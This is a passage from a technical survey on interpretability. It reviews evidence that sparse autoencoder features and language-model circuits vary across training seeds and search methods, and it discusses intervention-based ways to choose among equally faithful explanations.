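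Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while adding features or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, using many more runs. They estimated how often each feature reappears in a new run, and called it stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if at most 5%. The table shows some of their SAEs with 16,384 features. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

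| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

With a similar number of active features, the ReLU SAE is more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well. Lower fidelity does not explain the whole difference in stability. The second ReLU SAE has almost the same explained variance as the first TopK SAE and is still more stable, although it uses nearly three times as many active features.

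Song and colleagues were more optimistic about TopK SAEs. On Pythia 160M, matched features had an average cosine of 0.80, and TopK SAEs were more consistent than ReLU SAEs. The results differ from Paulo and Belrose's partly because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches, and because it uses only the decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose required the encoder to agree too. Song and colleagues also used half as many features and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Many features in their ReLU SAEs almost never activated, which lowered the average for those SAEs.

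Within a single SAE, too, more common features are more likely to recur across training runs. In the TopK runs of Song and colleagues, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. This is a problem for anyone looking for a rare but important behaviour, because the relevant features are the least likely to recur.

### What stable and unstable features contribute

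For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, they switched off a random selection of stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. They used more unstable features to compensate for their activating less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features). Removing the stable features still reduced explained variance much more than removing the unstable ones, which barely reduced it. When they put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2, removing the stable features also harmed its next-token predictions far more.

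Unstable features mostly responded to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles. Among features with good automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

As a group, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable features, and the main dimensions from one run also accounted for the unstable features of other runs, so the unstable features were not just noise. This matches the circle example, where the plane recurs even though the three directions within it do not. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but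 the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%.

The results for GPT-2 are much less clear than those for the artificial case. Its unstable features effectively spanned about 60% of the 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a random direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues got better evidence by training a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run. It worked almost as well on other runs, so the unstable features do tend to lie in the same region. They acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature arises from an arbitrary choice of directions within a shared subspace.

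More training did not remove the instability. The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Matching directions with different effects

Features from different training runs can share a direction but affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The test removes a feature's contribution at one layer, runs the rest of the network, and records how the output changes. It then does the same for the matched feature from another run. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

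The share of matched pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. Some of the failures were poor matches, but even among pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, the pass rates were 59%, 79% and 89%.

A formula in the study helps to explain the failures. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' coefficients across all parts of the images, and $r$ the relative size of those coefficients. At the layer where the features act, the relative error is

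$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Choosing the best possible $r$ reduces this to $1 - c^2\rho^2$. With $c = 0.7$, the error is at least 0.51 even if the features always activate together, which is about twice the limit of 0.25 that Li set for the output. To meet that limit, the product of the two cosines must be at least 0.87. The common threshold of 0.7 is therefore too lenient for treating matched features as interchangeable.

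### Adding a penalty on the weights

Penalties can reduce the number of near-equivalent solutions, as they do for linear surrogates. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added the squared size of the SAE's weights to its loss:

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\big).$$

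The language-model experiments used TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 70M with three seeds. The decoder directions had a fixed length, so the penalty affected only the encoder. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the share of active features that met a strict matching criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The number of shared features rose much less than the percentage. At the sparsest setting, the penalty left only 1,699 of the 16,384 features in use, so the number shared rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Most of the apparent gain came from having fewer features to match. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would give much the same result, but they did not train one. The starting figure of 2% is oddly low compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on a related model, so the improvement might be smaller with a different training set-up.

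They also tested whether adding a feature's direction to the activations as the model generates text would steer the text towards the expected concept. This worked in 6.3% of trials without the penalty and 13.0% with it. However, the second figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures lowers it to 8.0%, a much smaller improvement.

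### Surrogates that imitate a computation

While an SAE reproduces activations at one point in a network, a transcoder uses a list of sparse features to predict the output of an MLP layer (a block of simple units called neurons) from the layer's input. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarities above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run.

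| Features in the transcoder | Shared features | Share of all features | Shared features that match a neuron |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

Making the transcoder about 32 times as large only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. In every transcoder except the largest, most shared features closely matched one of the layer's own neurons, which are part of the network whatever surrogate one trains. The other features retained much of their random starting position, so it is not surprising that they depend on the seed. In a transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder directions of these other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, compared with about zero for features that matched neurons.

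Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether transcoders respond to small changes in the input as the original layer does. A publicly available transcoder for the same layer scored about 0.3 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that matched neurons reached this score by themselves, while the remaining features reached about 0.05. A transcoder can therefore predict a layer's output without reproducing much of how that output depends on the input.

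Stable features do not always match neurons. JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features shared about 67,000 of them between runs, but had only about 13,000 that matched neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what the remaining shared features represent. They also examined two cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. They did not compare runs of these with different seeds, so how much these surrogates depend on the seed remains open.

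### Useful descriptions or the network's own structure

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a practical way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses. Song and colleagues reply that consistency is achievable and that researchers should demand it. The evidence partly supports both views. Unstable features are well described as one workable choice among many, but stable features recur in nearly every run and carry most of the useful information, which would be hard to explain if they were arbitrary.

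A control experiment supports this. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the features could still score highly. The two models could therefore be told apart by the stability of their features, but not by how plausible the explanations were. The stable features of the real GPT-2 must depend on something it learned in training.

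Finding the same features in several runs is still weaker than showing that the network uses them. The runs share an architecture, objective and data, so they can agree because they share a bias, just as ridge regression gave nearly the same weights for three different teachers. Initialization can also create agreement. Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably contributed to another group's success in matching features across layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski raised the share of transcoder features whose encoders resembled a neuron from 11% to 92% by initializing the encoders at neuron directions, and training reached the same loss. Several runs initialized this way would presumably agree more closely, but much of that agreement would come from the researchers' choice of initialization.

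Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as necessary but not sufficient for finding a network's true features. Low agreement can be misleading when an SAE has more features than the data require. In one simulation, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features to describe data built from 80. The best-matching learned features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true ones, but the average between runs was only 0.77. Each run had found close copies of the true features, and the runs differed mainly in their extra features.

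Seed dependence is a more serious problem for claims that a feature is absent. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. A single SAE is not enough for that check, because a feature missing from one run may appear in another. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

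## Different circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that can carry out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, after researchers switch off the rest. They treat the circuit as an explanation of the behaviour and judge it by how well it reproduces the network's answers. That makes it a surrogate, although it is taken from the network instead of being trained from scratch. Very different circuits can reproduce the network's answers well enough to pass this test.

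### What makes a circuit a surrogate

In a language model, the parts are usually attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge connects two parts if the earlier one's output is part of the later one's input. A circuit keeps some of the edges and cuts the rest. Its circuit error is one minus its fidelity to the full network.

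A researcher can cut an edge by replacing its signal with zero, with its average value, or with its value on a corrupted prompt, which is the original with some crucial words changed. The last option is more lenient because a corrupted prompt usually has the same grammar and length as the original, so the edges outside the circuit still supply that information.

Predictively equivalent trees count as one explanation, but two circuits with the same outputs can be competing explanations, because each is a claim about which parts of the network produce the behaviour. If the behaviour is overdetermined, both circuits may be sufficient for it, but neither describes everything the network does.

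### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched networks small enough to test every circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors.

A circuit shows where the computation happens but not what it is. Here, an interpretation assigns each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output must match the neuron's activation. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

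A second XOR network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. A list of 24 interpretations for one of these circuits shows why there are so many. One neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. It computes "not both" if activations above −0.003 count as "on", and "neither" if the cut-off is 0.321. Both readings are valid, and the network itself doesn't specify a cut-off.

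Other interpretations differ even less. The first two on the list assign different gates to the output neuron, but these gates give different outputs only when both neurons feeding it are "off", which no input causes. The surrogates $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ are equivalent in the same way when the two inputs are always equal. The totals therefore include many explanations that match on everything that happens in the network, though the different locations and cut-offs are real differences between explanations.

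Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. For a perfect match, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm must have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They tried only two algorithms on the first network, and both fitted perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching them to neurons. On the second network they tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted. This test rules out far more candidates than circuit error does, but more than one explanation still passes.

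As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. The true numbers of interpretations are higher, because this search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

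Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then stopped changing significantly, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for duplicate solutions. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, but they are also vastly larger than these networks, so it is hard to tell which effect would be larger.

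In one larger test, a network learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers had 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network therefore has at least that many if its earlier layers have any valid circuit. But the layers the researchers searched were again only three neurons wide. XOR is also an easy test, because a circuit has to get only four input combinations right. A language task can have thousands of prompts, which might rule out most of the alternative circuits.

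### Almost separate circuits in GPT-2

Strict ablation does not seem to rule out all the alternative circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for different circuits in GPT-2 small that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is Mary, and a circuit passes if it gives Mary a higher probability than John. The paper mostly sets the cut edges to zero, which is the strictest of the usual options.

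Their search gives every edge $e$ an adjustable score $l_e$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability of keeping the edge. After finding one circuit $R$, they search again with an extra penalty,

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the network. The penalty discourages the second circuit from using the first one's edges.

The method found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of about 32,500. Both produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. On eight other language tasks, similar pairs overlapped by 5% to 11%. Without the penalty, circuits from different random seeds overlapped by about 20%, so an ordinary search also returns quite different circuits.

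The two circuits share 96 edges, about twice the 46 or so expected from random selections of the same sizes, even though the search was avoiding overlap. Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance. The shared edges also seem to matter. When the researchers removed the first circuit from GPT-2 and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 missing edges are very important or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit's remaining edges.

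Further searches suggest that the circuits have a small common core. Twenty circuits found with the penalty had about 930 edges each, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone produced the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues then found a circuit of just three edges that was right 86.7% of the time.

They argue that even these three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full network leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, which is odd because the edges form a single chain, and cutting one should already break it. Removing any two reduces accuracy to about 31%. When they barred all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, though they found good circuits when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. I think no single edge is essential, but a circuit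 for the whole task probably needs at least one of the three.

The three-edge circuit also raises doubts about the test. It connects the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head, then to the output. It omits the inputs that would determine which words the head attends to, so the head attends to all the earlier words equally. Previous research on GPT-2 found that this head makes the words it attends to less likely. John appears twice in the sentence and Mary once, so the circuit may simply be penalising the name that appears more often, while the full network could be doing something much more sophisticated.

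Some of the variety among circuits comes from using a loose definition of fidelity. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to get the name right, and by 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token.

### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that low-overlap circuits should exist. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to the network's outputs, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. There are usually far more circuits than distinguishable sums. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges out of 20. If the network has one output and we divide its range into 1,000 narrow intervals, some interval must contain the sums of at least 185 circuits.

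In general, there are $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits with $s$ of the network's $E$ edges. If no edge changes an output by more than $B$, the number of distinguishable results, to a precision of $\delta$, is at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^D,$$

where $D$ is the number of outputs over all prompts. If $\binom{E}{s}$ is greater than $K$, at least two circuits have nearly the same effect. To guarantee that two such circuits also have little overlap, the proof requires

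$$\frac{\binom{E}{s}}{K} > 1 + V_\tau,$$

where $V_\tau$ is an upper limit on how many circuits overlap with a given one by more than the permitted share $\tau$.

The counting argument depends on strong assumptions. Edges must have nearly additive effects, although removing an edge in a real network changes what later parts compute. The right answer must also have a clear lead over the others, and every circuit's outputs must differ from the full network's by less than half that lead. This last assumption already makes every circuit faithful. The counting argument itself doesn't rule out two circuits that have the same effect and are both wrong.

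The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof treats each attention head and MLP block as one edge, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small and fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits. Each output at least doubles $K$, so with two names to score per prompt, the condition fails once there are 78 prompts. The condition is only sufficient, so low-overlap circuits can exist when it fails, and the finer edges in the experiments allow many more combinations. Still, the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

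### Separate groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied smaller circuits in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using questions that take two steps to answer. One question required the model to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* and then use that to reach the answer, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer is Simba. This typically made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, to the final one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons in the same way never did.

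Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

| Model | Questions tested | Answer changed by all 12 neurons | Answer changed by each of two separate subsets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits (the model's raw scores), but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the results for one of the models.

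Additive effects could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 4.5, any five neurons are enough to erase it, and the 12 include two separate groups of five. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. The real effects were roughly additive, so the separate subsets may be parts of one distributed signal rather than distinct mechanisms.

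These subsets are not quite circuits, because they are sufficient to change an answer only while the rest of the network keeps running, which is easier than producing the answer alone. Some of the effect was also general disruption, since activations from an unrelated question typically removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the models' scores and did not check that each one changes the text the model writes. However, the search covered only 12 neurons per question, so it would have missed any alternatives elsewhere in the network.

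### How much a circuit search varies

Most researchers run a circuit search once. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the resulting circuit changes with the data or settings. They tested EAP-IG, a popular method, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, averages the estimates over many prompts and keeps the most important edges.

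Resampling the prompts with replacement 100 times gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.56. Rephrasing the prompts gave 0.80, though this average excludes one of the three tasks. The researchers tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling to count as stable.

Part of the variation comes from the network. In GPT-2, even exact measurements of an edge's importance varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With EAP, the simpler method that EAP-IG builds on, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When estimates are this noisy, edges near the cut-off can easily be included in one circuit and left out of another.

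Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a task where the model must give a year later than a given one, two EAP-IG circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model shared only 3 of their 35 edges, yet were about equally faithful, each disagreeing with the model on about 20% of prompts. This looks like a true Rashomon effect. On the name task, circuits from two versions of the method shared one edge out of 14, but circuits for that task disagreed with the model on around 70% of prompts, so the difference between them is only weak evidence about how many good explanations exist.

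Méloux and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of unstable results. We would expect instability if many circuits were equally good, but noisy estimates could also produce it. More prompts or better estimates would reduce that noise.

### When different circuits do the same thing

Circuits with different edges may implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. A model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using groups of words that ranged from rare to common.

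The circuits for rare words were larger and had different edges, but this does not necessarily mean the models had a special mechanism for rare words. Edges found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same group of words also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

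The same tests could detect a real difference. The researchers trained small networks to use two separate rules, confirmed that different parts carried them out, and found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. This makes the result for rare words more convincing, but it does not exclude differences at a finer level, such as between neurons within one MLP block.

Other changes to a task do seem to involve different mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

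In one task, a prompt lists several objects and their boxes, then asks what is in one of the boxes. Fidelity here is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that a circuit recovers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a fidelity of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Many of the one-way failures may be smaller than this, because any loss larger than the estimated sampling noise counted as a failure.

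A single circuit can also have high fidelity while combining two mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition had a fidelity of −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task had a fidelity of 0.12 on addition. When Rai and colleagues mixed the two sets of prompts and searched for one circuit, the circuit they found had a fidelity of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, and 98% of its edges came from the two separate circuits.

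Overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative. The pairs of variants that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, not far below the 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. Chen and colleagues' two circuits overlapped by only 0.04 but gave the same answers on the same prompts.

That test also has to keep only the edges that the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any part that appears in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which makes different circuits look equally good because of edges the search did not select.

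### Consistent parts, different connections

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) appear to contradict much of this. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the most important 10% of the network's parts. When the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were very consistent across prompts. Under EAP-IG, parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits typically made up 89% of each prompt's circuit.

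But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Individual neurons were less consistent but more specific. The common neurons made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, but removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29 percentage points more than removing another task's. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons, so they were not both consistent and specific either.

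Some of the consistency was almost inevitable because EAP-IG ranked MLP blocks so highly that they made up over 90% of the circuits for both Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and each circuit has 23 parts. Any two circuits made entirely of MLP blocks would therefore share at least 20 parts, whatever the prompt or task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 parts shared by all six tasks' circuits were also MLP blocks.

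The results mostly do not conflict, because the studies compare different things. Li and Subramani measure whether the same parts matter for different prompts, while Chen and colleagues ask whether a different search can find another circuit for the same prompts. A model could use the same parts for every prompt in a task and still have alternative circuits that the search never returns.

The studies also count different units. Two circuits can use the same heads and MLP blocks but connect them differently. The table gives the Jaccard index between circuits for the same task.

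| Study | What it compares | How the searches differed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Chen and colleagues | Edges | Second search penalised overlap | 4–11% |
| Chen and colleagues | Heads and MLP blocks | Second search penalised overlap | 49–93% |
| Chen and colleagues | Edges | Random seed | 19–26% |
| Méloux and colleagues | Edges | Resampled prompts | 56% |
| Li and Subramani | Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG or another method, RelP | 23% |
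| Li and Subramani | Neurons | EAP-IG or another method, RelP | 16% |

The first two rows describe the same pairs of circuits. The two circuits in each pair overlap far more in their parts than in their edges, partly because each circuit includes most of the network's parts. For the name task, the circuits included 68% and 73% of the parts, so random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. The actual overlap was 64%.

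In Li and Subramani's comparison of methods, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by an average of 23%, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by an average of 56%. The choice of method therefore affected which parts appeared in the circuit more than the choice of task did, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that each task has one circuit.

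## Narrowing the set by asking the network more

Researchers can run a neural network on any input, read every number inside it, and change any of those numbers partway through. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural scientists rarely have such access to what they study. An analyst with several equally faithful surrogates can therefore look for an experiment where the surrogates' predictions differ, run it on the network, and drop those that were wrong.

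### Pulling correlated inputs apart

For the teacher $x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.99, the surrogate $2x_1$ has an $R^2$ of 0.995. Now draw $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently and score the same surrogate again. The teacher's output has a variance of 2, and so does the error $x_2 - x_1$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{2}{2} = 0.$$

The surrogate's score is now zero, no better than always guessing the average. The 0.5 given earlier was for a surrogate refitted on the new inputs. The score of $2x_2$ also drops to zero, while $x_1 + x_2$ keeps its perfect score.

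The rest of the Rashomon set shrinks too. With a tolerance of 0.01 in $R^2$, each weight could be anywhere from about −0.41 to 2.41 when the inputs were correlated, but only from 0.86 to 1.14 when they are independent. The sum of the weights still ranges from 1.8 to 2.2, because the correlated data already constrained it that tightly.

A single well-chosen input can narrow the set considerably, as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ did earlier. To break this kind of tie, the two features must take different values. They rarely differ much in ordinary data, so an input that clearly breaks the tie will usually look odd.

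### Inputs the network may never meet

This is a real weakness. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, about three quarters of the independently drawn ones have a gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$ that is wider than in over 99.7% of ordinary inputs. Training did nothing to make the network's outputs sensible for such inputs. A loan network's output for a 25-year-old with 40 years of employment may just reflect its starting weights, and a surrogate that fails to match that output could still describe very well how the network treats real applicants.

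Whether that matters depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* matches queries to purposes: ordinary inputs for a description, new kinds of input for a prediction, and interventions for claims about control. "On applicants like last year's, $2x_1$ predicts the network's output" is a description, and a fidelity of 0.995 is good evidence for it. "The network ignores $x_2$" means that the output stays the same when $x_2$ changes and $x_1$ does not, so only inputs that vary in this way can test it. Someone who defends $2x_1$ by saying that such inputs never occur is defending only the description, not the claim that the network ignores $x_2$.

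An analyst can also query the network on inputs fairly close to ordinary ones. If both inputs are 1, lowering $x_2$ to 0.7 creates a gap of 0.3 between them, and about 3% of ordinary inputs have a larger gap. The teacher then outputs 1.7, while $2x_1$ gives 2. With a real network, the change has to be large enough for the disagreement to stand out from the errors that every readable surrogate makes.

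Networks that behave identically may also stop doing so when conditions change. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks, differing only in their random seeds, to imitate an optimal driver in a simulated taxi task with limited fuel. They used a program that follows every situation a driver can reach to confirm that 82 of the networks behaved identically over five jobs and always completed them. The rankings of the ten input features still often differed between these networks. They then gave five of these networks more jobs. The table shows each network's probability of completing them all.

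| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

None of the five networks ever completed nine jobs, although the driver they imitated always completes ten. They agree perfectly with the driver on one set of situations and diverge from it just outside that set, as surrogates do with a teacher, although nobody would read these networks as explanations.

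The study does not show that the feature rankings predicted which networks would fail. The rankings in the published table are also fairly similar, and the same five features are in the top half of every ranking. Two extra tasks separated the networks much more clearly than the rankings did.

### Choosing questions on which the surrogates disagree

The two trees for the loan network, one based on income and a steady job and the other on savings and a guarantor, give different predictions for 27% of applicants. Only those applicants can help an analyst choose between the trees, so an analyst who queries the network about 1,000 random applicants wastes about 730 queries.

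Neither tree matches the network's answers. Whenever exactly one tree approves an applicant, the network approves too, so each tree is wrong about roughly half of the disputed cases. This is more useful than if one tree had matched every answer, because it points to the correct explanation, which is that the network approves anyone either tree approves.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn the idea into a procedure with a guarantee:

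1. Start with every candidate description that fits the existing observations.
2. Find the cheapest permitted change to an observed input on which two candidates disagree. The cost measures how far the change departs from that input.
3. Make the change, run the network, and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong answer.
4. Repeat until no change that costs at most $R$ separates any of the survivors.

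If the correct description was among the initial candidates, it remains at the end, and every other remaining candidate makes the same predictions as it does for every permitted change within $R$. All the remaining candidates therefore predict the network correctly for these changes, including ones that nobody tried. The limit $R$ specifies how far from ordinary inputs this conclusion applies.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that classify images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two counts, and the label depends on whether that digit is at least 5. In the observed images, high digits were reddish and low ones greenish, so a network could use either shape or colour to predict the label. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones, but when the researchers edited one digit, the networks' predictions differed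 from the shape-based label 26% of the time.

The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, with a total cost of 4.0, to establish how a network would respond to every permitted edit. The total cost was 33.9 when edits were chosen at random, and 5.3 when they were chosen at random from those on which the candidates disagreed. Most of the reduction therefore came from skipping edits on which the candidates agreed, and relatively little from choosing the lowest-cost edit among the rest. The final guarantee held in all 1,728 runs where the correct description was among the candidates.

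The guarantee can fail without warning when the correct description is not among the candidates. In three networks, the first digit's colour controlled the output through a separate pathway that no candidate included. All the candidates made the same wrong assumption about one internal unit, so the procedure never tested it. When the researchers allowed interventions on that unit and a larger $R$, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees. Since readable surrogates are rarely exact, an analyst should save some queries for random checks, even where all the surrogates agree.

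### Two pathways to one answer

If two circuits give the same output for every input, the analyst can only tell them apart by changing something inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy it. The output is $A$ OR $B$, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it always equals $X$.

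Here a circuit sets the parts it leaves out to 0. Keeping only $A$, only $B$, or both parts gives the right output for both inputs, so these three circuits tie with perfect fidelity. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0.

A preference for small circuits makes matters worse because it eliminates {A, B}, the only complete account of the network, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping the names of $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two parts alike can break the tie.

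We now set $A$ or $B$ by hand. A circuit that leaves out a part predicts that setting that part has no effect. The table gives the network's output and each circuit's prediction.

| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | $X$ | 0 | $X$ | $X$ |
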